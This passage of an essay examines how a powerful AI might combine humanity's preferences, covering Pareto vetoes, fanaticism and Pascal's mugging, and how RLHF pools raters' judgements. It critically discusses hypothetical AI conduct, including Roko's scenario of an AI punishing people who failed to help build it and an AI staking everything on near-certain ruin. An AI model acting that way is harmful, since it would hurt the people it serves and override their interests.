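The same rule lets Gregg stop the AI from helping Steve, because anything that improves a heretic's life makes the world worse by Gregg's standards. The AI might be able to compensate Gregg. One reader imagined nine heretics and a fanatic, with 20 cakes to share. Each heretic gains 1 from a cake, and the fanatic gains 1 from each cake he gets and loses 1 from each cake a heretic gets. If the fanatic gets 11 cakes and the heretics get one each, each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2.

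The heretics' share shrinks quickly as the number of fanatics grows, because each fanatic must get at least as many cakes as all the heretics put together. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people had preferences like these, everyone else would have to share at most one cake in every 8,001.

Cederborg replied that nothing could compensate some people for an outcome they object to. Suppose Gregg would rather have no AI than one that lets heretics go unpunished, whatever else it gave him. Punishing Steve, whom Gregg considers a heretic, makes Steve worse off, and sparing him makes Gregg worse off, so no option is a Pareto improvement. Even an AI that did nothing would be worse for Gregg than no AI, because he would see it as failing in its duty to punish. One such fanatic and one person who objects to being punished are enough to rule out every option, even in a population of billions.

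The reader estimated a 20 per cent chance that objections like this would rule out every Pareto improvement. The reader suggested that Gregg's conviction might not survive reflection, or that the AI might create a successor that couldn't punish anyone and therefore had no duty to. Cederborg answered that someone like Gregg would see creating such a successor as the same as refusing to punish. He added that reflection would have to change everyone who held such a view, because one remaining fanatic would be enough to rule out every Pareto improvement.

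The reader came to agree with Cederborg about the original baseline and suggested replacing it with one in which the AI already exists but does nothing, so that Gregg could no longer object to its existence. Cederborg then imagined another believer, who does not think an AI that never acts is in charge of the world. This believer accepts the new baseline and considers any action by an AI that spares heretics worse than that baseline. The reader found him less convincing, and he does seem stranger than Gregg, but one such believer is enough for Cederborg's objection.

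Ignoring hostile preferences would not solve the problem either. In another of Cederborg's examples, two followers of ancient Egyptian religion want to restore different temples. Builders once used the stones of the older temple for the newer one, so the AI can't restore both. Each man thinks an AI that can restore the temple he favors has a duty to do so, and that an AI that neglects this duty should not decide the world's future. Although neither man wishes anyone harm, together they can block every option.

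Cederborg points out that economists who call a policy a Pareto improvement usually ignore people who want heretics to suffer. An AI that followed the definition literally could not ignore anyone, so its builders would have to decide which objections deserve a veto.

If some Pareto improvements remain, the protection they offer depends on the baseline. Suppose that without superintelligence, Steve would die in a war. A life of servitude might be slightly better for him than dying, so the rule would allow the AI to give him that life.

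### A separate domain for each person

People would have fewer reasons to block one another's plans if they didn't have to share a world. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes that AI systems run a simulated universe for each person and adapt it to that person's idealised preferences. Ana could have her dam in her universe, and Ben could have his park in his. People who accepted a common set of values could also share a universe, and leave it if they later disagreed. Yampolskiy claims that this is better for everyone except those who value other people getting less of what they want.

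Gregg is one of those people. His universe could contain an unconscious imitation of Steve, but he wants the real Steve to burn. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget they are in a simulation. Gregg might then believe the AI had punished Steve, but that belief wouldn't satisfy his preference, which is about Steve himself. Maya's wish would also remain unsatisfied if her universe only imitated a world with rights, because she wants real people to have them. The AI would still have to divide the computing power between everyone's universes, so the builders would still need a way to settle competing claims.

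Roko's *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024) suggests something similar, in which each person has an AI advocate and shared rules forbid unwanted torture and using one's own utopia as a weapon. Roko argues that separate domains would make these rules easier to enforce, since most human conflicts arise between people who live close together.

In a reply to Roko, Cederborg assumed the rules worked perfectly and looked for a way to hurt Steve without breaking them. If we apply his example to Gregg, Gregg's advocate creates a mind that Steve could have become under other circumstances. The mind believes it has a duty to exist, so it consents enthusiastically to its creation. Nobody tortures it, but its own thoughts make it suffer terribly. Steve regards it as a version of himself and is horrified.

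Roko replied that Gregg's advocate should not be able to know that Steve exists. Cederborg pointed out that this would require deleting many of the memories people have of one another, which would make it harder to work out what they would want on reflection. Roko also conceded that Gregg's advocate might create a victim who resembled somebody else. For such cases, Roko suggested requiring informed consent and perhaps limiting how much of a created mind's life can be miserable, but doubted that there is a neat boundary. For example, someone might want companions designed to enjoy serving him. Banning them would prevent an unequal relationship, but also lives that the companions would have enjoyed.

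Roko also suggested letting people stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up the same amount of resources as it uses. Cederborg objected that this would favour people who need very little. If everyone starts with an equal share, ten people could give up nine of their ten shares to shut down nine other people's utopias. They would each have a tenth of a share left, which might be all they wanted.

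Andrew Critch's concept of boundaries offers a more general way to define domains. A boundary is an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. Critch argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that game theory and bargaining theory lack this concept. A negotiation could start from a disagreement point at which nobody crosses anyone else's boundary. Burning Steve would cross the boundary of his skin, while Steve's heresy crosses no boundary of Gregg's, so Gregg could not demand concessions in return for leaving Steve unburned. Cederborg denies that this starting point could rest on an implicit agreement among everyone, because people like Gregg would never accept it. The AI's builders could still impose it without such an agreement.

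They would also have to rank boundaries, because some lie inside others. Maya would want the AI to cross a family's fence to stop a parent from beating a child. But a ranking would not help the mind that Gregg's advocate created, because its suffering comes from its own thoughts and nothing crosses into it from outside.

Cederborg would rather stop Gregg's advocate from adopting the wish to punish Steve, which would remove its reason for creating that mind. His rule works less well for the created minds, because a mind that doesn't exist yet can't refuse a preference about its own life, and its designer can make sure it will approve.

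## The expected total over possible worlds and what happens in the actual one

An AI that ignored every hostile preference would still have to choose between policies without knowing how they would turn out. If it maximises the aggregate objective, it compares them by their expected utility under that objective, which we can call net utility because it combines the totals from many possible worlds. But people live in only one of those worlds, and the total there is the policy's actual utility. Economists similarly distinguish between judging a policy ex ante, by people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, and ex post, by what happens afterwards. An AI can't choose by actual utility because it doesn't know the future, but it can look at how the possible totals vary, which their average doesn't show.

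### Betting everything

Suppose the AI can take a bet that doubles everything of value with probability 0.51 and otherwise destroys it all. The bet multiplies the expected total by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so the AI accepts. If it wins, it is offered the same bet again and accepts for the same reason.

| Rounds | Expected total | Total if every bet wins | Chance that anything remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 per cent |
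| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51 per cent |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | 0.12 per cent |
| 100 | 7.24 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 6 in 10³⁰ |

After ten rounds the expected total is 22 per cent higher than at the start, but that whole total comes from the one case in 840 where every bet wins. In the other 839, everyone has lost everything. People's dislike of risk doesn't change this calculation, because each win doubles utility, which already reflects how much risk each person would accept in their own life.

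The odds don't cause the problem either. If the AI instead made 10,000 separate bets of one unit each, winning each with probability 0.51, its expected gain would be 200 units, and it would come out ahead about 98 per cent of the time. Wins and losses would largely cancel, keeping actual utility fairly close to net utility. In the doubling game, the first loss ends the game, so no later wins can offset it.

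A common defence of maximising expected value relies on this averaging. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* discusses Bradley Monton's reply that each of us lives only once, and too briefly for the results to average out. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different agents, so maximising could still be a good policy for all of them together. This is convincing for a thousand charities with separate projects, but much less so for a single AI that settles the world's future in a few enormous choices, because those are also too few for the results to average out.

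### Pascal's mugging

In the doubling game, the AI at least knows the odds. Yudkowsky described a harder case in 2007, called Pascal's mugging. Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, the promise is worth 1,000 happy days to him, and he hands over the wallet.

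One reply is that larger promises are less believable. This works only if credibility falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty that would do this by lowering the probability of any hypothesis in which one person can affect vast numbers of others. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who applied the penalty would have to keep denying that they had such influence, even with overwhelming evidence that they did. This is a serious drawback for a very capable AI, which might really have that much influence.

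The problem can arise without a liar, as in a case that Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000 to give away. Spending it on bednets will certainly save one person from malaria. Spending it on research into positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and the same is true if the number of lives is finite but large enough.

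Fanaticism is the view that for any sure gain, and any probability above zero, there is some finite gain so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the sure gain.

### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give an argument that doesn't assume expected value is the right standard. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the chance by a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

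Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. We can respond in three ways. We can accept that the last ticket is better, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. We can say that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in probability, which they call timidity. Or we can reject transitivity, the principle that a series of improvements must lead to something better, but an AI with a utility function can't do that.

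Timidity usually means putting a bound on utility. Besides the difficulties with caps on people's welfare, this makes an AI extremely cautious about good outcomes. One of Beckstead and Thomas's examples is a choice between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the upper bound, the AI chooses the first gamble to avoid the extra second.

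A bound on the world's total also makes decisions depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose the AI again converts each total T into T/(T + 100), and must choose between adding 10 units for certain and tossing a coin to add either 21 or nothing. If the world otherwise contains nothing of value, the certain gain scores higher, at 0.091 against an expected 0.087 for the coin toss. If the ancient Egyptians had lives worth 900 units in all, the coin toss scores higher, at an expected 0.90103 against 0.90099. The AI would therefore need to estimate the value of ancient Egyptian lives before deciding what to do in the valley. Wilkinson adapts this objection from population ethics and finds this dependence on the past more absurd than fanaticism.

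A bound on the total doesn't stop the AI from favoring very unlikely benefits either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the total is already near its bound, so further benefits add little to it. The AI might therefore choose a benefit that would reach only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory were true, over a modest benefit to everyone alive.

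The other way to avoid the problem is to ignore very small probabilities. A simple cut-off fails because the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but the chance of those years going in any one exact way is below it. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version that ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. This version still gives strange results near the threshold. It would rank a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives no higher than a chance of creating one, if the first probability were a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold and the second just above it.

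Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism face a dilemma. They can deny that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same number leaves the better gamble better, though this principle seems true. Otherwise, they must accept that somewhere an imperceptible fall in probability matters more than any gain in value. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

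Fanaticism has its own problems. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, but every possible result is finite. A fanatical AI would therefore rank every result below the gamble itself and exchange its winnings, however large, for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a version of this problem, even if it doesn't use expected utility. They also show that anyone who follows a reckless theory must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite good, as the believer in salvation did.

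Adding people's utilities can make the whole objective fanatical even if only one person's utility function is. If Ana's utility function is the only unbounded one and has any positive weight, the AI will accept a gamble that almost certainly ruins everyone else, as long as the prize is large enough by her standards. Similarly, Beckstead and Thomas find that a person who is unsure which theory of value is correct, and who maximises expected utility across the theories, will be reckless if they have any confidence at all in a reckless theory.

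Someone looking for the true theory of value may reasonably agree with Wilkinson, but the builders of an AI that nobody can overrule have to consider which mistake would be worse. An AI with a bounded objective would make some strange choices, mostly in unusual circumstances, while one with a fanatical objective could give up everything people have for a gamble that would almost certainly yield nothing.

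### Policies that everyone approves in advance

People can lose heavily in the actual world even when the total is exactly what the AI expected. Suppose 1,000 people have 10 units of utility each, and the AI can choose one of them at random, raise that person to 20,000 and leave everyone else with nothing. Each person's expected utility is 20, twice what they have, so all 1,000 approve. The total is certain to rise from 10,000 to 20,000, so net utility and actual utility are equal, even though 999 people lose everything.

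Harsanyi's conditions require the AI to follow unanimous preferences between prospects, so it must hold this lottery. Diamond's complaint about the heart was that the AI wouldn't prefer a fair chance, whereas the complaint here is about what happens after everyone has had one.

People who lose ex post do not always have grounds for complaint. Suppose a vaccine causes each person 0.01 units of discomfort and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100 units to a disease. Each person's expected gain is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 units. In the actual world, about 999 people in every 1,000 get only a sore arm, because they would never have caught the disease. The vaccine leaves as large a share of people worse off as the lottery does, but they lose almost nothing, while the lottery ruins its losers.

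It isn't even clear what it means for everyone to approve in advance. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. Suppose the AI has drawn the winning ticket but nobody has looked at it. If we refer to the 1,000 people by name, each has the same small chance of winning. But we could also refer to one of them as "the winner" and to another as "the youngest loser", who is certain to be ruined. The lottery improves everyone's prospects when we use their names, but not when we use these other descriptions. Mahtani concludes that an ex ante Pareto improvement is not well defined unless something limits which descriptions we may use.

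### Agreement for opposite reasons

In the lottery, everyone agreed about the odds, but people who disagree about them can support the same plan for incompatible reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor country with old traditions, separated by a river from a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge. Some inhabitants support it because they want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and people. The rest treasure that way of life, and support the bridge because they expect only a little extra traffic. Mongin argues that the organisation can't rely on their agreement, which he calls spurious unanimity, because their reasons conflict. *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, an article about his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to a war because each is confident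 of winning.

A new road in the valley would take 1 unit of utility each from Ana and Ben. Ana would gain 10 if the road brought visitors and lose 10 if it didn't, and she is 90 per cent sure that visitors will come. Ben would lose 10 if visitors came and gain 10 if they didn't, and he is 90 per cent sure that they won't.

| | What that person expects | If visitors come | If nobody comes |
|---|---|---|---|
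| Ana | 7 | 9 | −11 |
| Ben | 7 | −11 | 9 |
| Sum | 14 | −2 | −2 |

Both of them want the road, and their expected gains add up to 14, but the actual total falls by 2 whatever happens. They can't both be right about the visitors, so there is no possible world in which both get the gains they are counting on.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. An AI that gives Ana and Ben equal weight scores the road at −2 however likely it thinks visitors are, so it refuses to build a road that both of them want. To build it, the AI would have to favor one person's forecast and give one person's interests more weight. For example, it could accept Ana's forecast and give her more than 9/7 of Ben's weight. Mongin describes a theorem showing that the problem is general under some technical conditions. If people differ in both their probabilities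 and their utilities, an AI that satisfies the usual axioms and follows every unanimous strict preference must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If it must also satisfy strong Pareto, no consistent set of preferences meets all the requirements.

Mongin considers respecting unanimity only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. This avoids the contradiction, but he thinks it still defers to people too much, because they can agree on a probability and all be wrong. In his example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and few white ones. Each sees only their own ball and is asked whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball will think it is probably the only one, and will say that an even number is unlikely. If both say this, an observer can work out that both have drawn white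 balls, and should be sure that the number is even although both people think that unlikely.

An AI that knows what everyone knows is in the observer's position. This supports the usual practice of idealising preferences with the AI's own probabilities, which Pitis also thinks can be justified. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that visitors will come, Ben's idealised preference is against the road, and the unanimity disappears. But Ben has to accept that the AI knows better than he does, and he may not do so before it is built.

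### Weights that follow successful predictions

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what a shared AI should do if people keep their different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20, and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

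If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell prove that no robot maximising a sum with fixed weights can follow this policy, and that any such robot gives at least one of them a lower expected utility than the bet does.

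They then work out what a Pareto-optimal AI must do, meaning one whose policy nobody could improve for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without making it worse for another by theirs. It has to judge how well each action serves Alice using Alice's beliefs, and how well it serves Bob using Bob's. It must also change their weights as it observes the world. If they start with weights w₁ and w₂, the ratio between their weights becomes

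w₁ × P₁(observations) : w₂ × P₂(observations)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob originally gave to what the AI has since observed, given its actions. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the ratio to 0.9 : 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so Alice gets it all. When people share the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

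The weights can shift quickly. Suppose the AI observes ten events in a row, and Alice gave each a probability of 90 per cent while Bob gave each 10 per cent. Each event multiplies her relative weight by nine, so after ten she has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times his weight. The AI would now impose a loss of 1,000 units on Bob to give Alice a millionth of a unit. Bob agreed to this because he thought there was only one chance in ten billion that all ten events would happen, so he hardly cared what would happen to him if they did.

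The rule also gives more weight to people whose confident predictions come true by luck. Suppose ten fair coins decide the events, and each of 8 billion people guesses at random but is 90 per cent confident in every guess. About 7.8 million of them will get all ten right. Each of them would then have about 357 times the weight of someone who sensibly gave every result 50 per cent.

The cake policy is a case of spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob expect 27 each, but the actual total is 30 whatever the cake's colour, and halving the cake would have given them a total of 40. Pitis similarly criticises a bargaining method by Desai and colleagues for being socially worse than it could be when the AI is better informed than the people it serves. He concludes that designers should try to make people's probabilities converge.

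Critch and Russell's practical reason for taking disagreement seriously is that two nations unable to agree on a policy for a shared AI might race to build separate ones, with less time to make either safe. A policy that lets each expect to win its bets is easier for both to accept. The result assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. It also requires the loser to keep to the agreement once the bets are settled. A powerful enough AI could force Bob to comply, but that would only make his position worse.

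### Losses for the sake of worlds that did not occur

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing because he would have had all of it if it had been green. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, isolates this feature. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The question is whether you should pay once the coin has landed tails.

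Paying is a pure loss in actual utility, since nothing you do now can bring you the $10,000. Net utility is judged before the toss, when a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent pays, because it chooses the policy that looked best from its starting point and keeps to it after learning which world it is in. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind on LessWrong, also in 2009.

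Updateless behaviour is less odd than it sounds. People buy insurance to cover a fire that usually doesn't happen, although they pay before they know whether it will. Someone who keeps a burdensome promise after getting what they wanted behaves more like an updateless agent, and we trust such people. An AI that could rewrite itself before the toss would make itself pay, because this improves its prospects.

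The danger is that an updateless AI would always rely on the probabilities it started with. An ordinary agent could correct a foolish initial belief by looking at the evidence, but an updateless one would still make sacrifices for worlds it once thought likely, even after learning the truth about its own. With an unbounded objective, it might ruin everyone in the actual world for enormous gains in a world it has already ruled out. This could happen only if its actions in the actual world affect what happens in the other one, as they do through Omega's prediction, but an AI may find such connections more often than people do.

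Roko's 2010 LessWrong post is a disputed application of this reasoning. It suggested that an AI built on CEV might punish people who had known how much good it could do but had not given everything they could to help create it. If people expected this, some would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner and save more lives. Once the AI existed, the punishment would be too late to change anyone's behaviour, so in the actual world it would only do harm, like paying Omega after tails.

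Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for several years, though he denied that the argument was sound. The main reply is that the threat works only if people's decisions depend on what the future AI will do, and nobody today can predict an unbuilt superintelligence the way Omega predicts you. A second is that people can refuse to give in to such threats, which leaves an AI nothing to gain by making them. A third is that people would be unlikely, on reflection, to want anyone tortured for giving too little to a research project. The first two seem strong enough to defeat the argument. The third depends on CEV working as intended, and would not protect anyone from an AI that added up utility across possible worlds.

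### Ordinary risk and faulty objectives

Some gap between net and actual utility is unavoidable, and a policy can be sensible even if it will probably achieve nothing. On most journeys, wearing a seat belt achieves nothing and is slightly uncomfortable. But people lose very little by wearing one when they don't need it, can estimate from accident records how likely they are to need it, and would stop wearing it if cars stopped crashing.

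The doubling game lacks the first of these features, because the most likely result of playing on is that everyone loses everything. Playing on could be reasonable if they were about to lose everything anyway, just as a patient who will certainly die without an operation can reasonably accept one that works one time in a hundred. But the AI in the doubling game gives up a good world that it could have kept.

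Pascal's mugging also differs from the seat belt case because evidence no longer affects the decision. If Pascal becomes a million times more doubtful, the mugger can promise a million times as much. Wilkinson would answer that very large stakes justify acting on very long odds. But when a made-up number can outweigh any amount of evidence, the AI's builders have good reason to question the objective before acting on it.

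The road in the valley doesn't involve a long shot. Its flaw appears when the AI scores it with a single set of probabilities, because the total is then −2 whichever set it uses. Ana and Ben's expected total of 14 came from adding two forecasts that can't both be right.

Deflecting an asteroid can be prudent or fanatical, depending on how likely it is to hit. If astronomers calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will kill all 8 billion people, deflecting it saves 800,000 lives on average. Most people would want an AI to spend 1 per cent of the world's income on this, even though the money would almost certainly turn out to be wasted. Now suppose that better measurements lower the chance to one in 10¹⁵. Deflecting the asteroid would then save, on average, less than a hundred-thousandth of a life today. If the AI's objective also counts 10⁴⁰ people who might live in the distant future, it may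 still spend the money, because with that many people the lower probability makes no difference to its decision. If it also spends the other 99 per cent on equally unlikely threats, people will go hungry to prevent disasters that almost certainly would never have happened.

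## What present AI systems show about combining preferences

No existing AI system computes humanity's idealised preferences or acts on their sum, so the evidence about combining preferences comes from much simpler cases. The most important is the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in which developers collect judgements from many people who disagree and turn those judgements into a single score.

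### One reward function for many raters

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes it, developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model to the pooled judgements, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model gives each response x a number r(x), chosen so that the formula

1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

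comes as close as possible to the share of raters who chose x over y. This is the Bradley–Terry model. It suits a single person who has one utility function and sometimes slips. Developers apply it to thousands of people with different utility functions, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices.

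Fitting that function aggregates preferences, even if nobody involved thought about voting rules, because one number has to represent what all the raters think of a response. This differs from the proposal for a very capable AI in two main ways. Raters judge pieces of text rather than futures for the world, and the developers use the judgements raters actually give rather than asking what they would think on reflection.

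Suppose 60 per cent of raters slightly prefer answer A, and 40 per cent strongly prefer answer B. The table shows their utilities on a common scale.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60 per cent of raters | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Utility for 40 per cent of raters | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.36 | **0.70** |
| Comparisons won if everyone picks the answer they like better | **60 per cent** | 40 per cent |

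The fitted reward for A is higher than the reward for B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training pushes the language model towards A. A single rater who was nearly indifferent and picked A 60 per cent of the time would produce the same rewards. The comparisons don't record how much the 40 per cent of raters who chose B cared.

This is the reverse of the utility monster, because a common but weak preference overrides a strong one.

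Careless raters can reduce the problem. Suppose each person's chance of choosing A over B follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by a number β that measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. With β = 5, the 60 per cent who prefer A choose it only 62 per cent of the time, because they barely care, while the others almost always choose B. Answer B then wins 62 per cent of all comparisons. Answer A wins only if the larger group chooses it more than five times in six, which requires β above about 16. The choices reflect how strongly people feel because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If raters never made mistakes, their choices would show only which answer they preferred.

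### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the outcome also depends on which responses the raters compare. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard reward learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from a voting method. Here, a response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged across all the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

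Suppose there is also a third answer, C, which is a slightly worse version of B. The 60 per cent rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the votes, so its score is 0.6. Answer B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its score is 0.7. The reward model now ranks B first, although a majority likes A best and nobody has changed how they rank A against B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such violations of the Condorcet criterion among the known defects of RLHF-style training.

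Here the change helps the people with more at stake, but only by luck. If C had been a worse version of A, it would have increased A's lead. So whoever chooses which responses to compare can influence the outcome, perhaps without meaning to.

Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 0.4 and A wins again with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport, long known in elections that use the Borda count, also applies to people who rate chatbots.

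Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility if individual utilities vary around the average independently for each response and with the same spread, apart from some unusual distributions. In their example of the two rankings differing, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

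If the 60 per cent in the earlier example had the strong preference and the 40 per cent the weak one, reliable raters would give the same answers, but A would have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no deterministic algorithm can always recover average utility if it sees only which option each anonymous person prefers. They also warn against overcorrecting, because serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

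They suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each response, so that developers can at least see where raters disagree. They tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred a harmful response to a safe one for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model that predicted ranges and ranked responses by a pessimistic estimate did so for 13.4 per cent. It correctly recognised helpful responses to ordinary questions 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. The disagreement in this dataset was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different values. Pessimism about contested responses might also work less well if a small group could make any response look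 contested.

### How far the average can fall

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained system delivers. In the example with the 60–40 split, choosing A gives a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. A method's overall distortion is its worst case over all possible populations.

They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β for everyone, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

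(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. For large β, this is about β/2. The table compares it with the highest distortion that RLHF can have if nothing limits how far training changes the language model.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven ceiling for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 per cent | 1.3 | 1.7 |
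| 5 | 99.3 per cent | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995 per cent | 5.0 | 25 |

The formula follows from the Bradley–Terry curve, which is steepest where people are nearly indifferent. With β = 10, an advantage of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing a response from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. An advantage of 1 is a hundred times as large but raises the chance to almost 100 per cent, an increase only about 20 times as large. Per unit of utility, a weak preference therefore changes the probability of choosing a response about five times as much as a strong one.

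Suppose, for example, that about 4.8 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. With β = 10, every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. Nothing in the data identifies the special response as the best, although its average utility is 0.048 and the average for each of the others is about 0.0095.

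A system that misses the special response has made a mistake only on some scales. Under range normalisation, the ordinary responses would average about 0.95. Gölz and colleagues take the common scale as given, so their results measure how well a method maximises average utility once somebody has decided how to compare people.

RLHF does much worse when the trained model must stay close to the original one, a restriction developers normally impose. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses, good, decent and fringe. One person in 5,000 values the fringe response at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the good response at 1, the decent one at 0.1 and the fringe one at 0. Almost all the comparisons involve the good response, which nearly always wins. The decent response beats it about 2.2 times in 10,000, and the fringe response about 2.5 times because the few people who value it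 almost always choose it. The fringe response therefore gets a higher reward than the decent one.

This would be harmless if the language model could learn to give the good response. But if the original model almost never gives it, and training has to keep the model close to the original, the choice is effectively between the other two. RLHF moves the model towards the fringe response, which gives one person in 5,000 what they want and has an average utility of 0.0002. The decent response would have had an average utility of 0.1, which is 500 times higher.

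Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this one RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If developers choose the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way, β doesn't limit the distortion. The researchers constructed these worst cases for their proofs, which don't show how often real training data resemble them. But the proofs do show that training on comparisons doesn't always favour majorities.

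Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't fit rewards, avoids the exponential failure. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat, on average, in a vote between the two. Since even the mixture with the highest average utility can't beat it, its average utility can't be too far below the highest. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion never exceeds the formula above, with or without the restriction, and whichever pairs the raters compare. But the method can't detect how strong preferences are when the data don't contain that information. If raters are perfectly reliable and 60 per cent slightly prefer A, it chooses A even if the other 40 per cent strongly prefer B.

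### Testing rules on real disagreement

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory, the study of methods for making collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. *Hidden Consensus* summarises their position as treating aggregation as a normative choice rather than a neutral step. The theorems above support this, since developers who fit one reward model have already adopted something close to the Borda count and so can't claim to be neutral.

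Developers can use theory to work out which properties a rule has, but they still have to decide which properties matter. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, a rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion chooses A, while a rule that maximises average utility chooses B.

Researchers have begun to build and compare alternatives. *Differential Voting* (2026) introduces training objectives that reproduce other voting rules, including Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. In its experiments, the objectives behave differently when preferences vary. *Hidden Consensus* also cites Ali and colleagues (2026), who found that a trained model's behaviour can change with the raters' demographic mix, the rating scale and how developers handle disagreements.

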